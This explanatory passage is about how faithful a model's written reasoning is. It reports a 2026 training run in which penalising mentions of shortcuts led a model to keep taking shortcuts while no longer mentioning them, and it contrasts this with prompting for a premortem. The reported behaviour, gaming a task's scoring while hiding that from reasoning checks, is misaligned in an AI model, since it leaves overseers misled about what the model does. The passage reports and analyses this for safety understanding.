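A model's written reasoning is an even less reliable guide to its behaviour if developers have trained it to avoid writing certain things. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

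Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts but not to stop taking them. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

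The incident involved a training penalty, which changes the model itself over many attempts. Asking for a premortem in a prompt affects only the current conversation and does not reward the model for hiding anything, so the incident is not evidence that naming a method makes a model conceal its reasons. It would be relevant if a developer trained a model to produce reasoning that looks like a premortem or a Bayesian update, because the model could learn to write the expected steps whether or not it used them.
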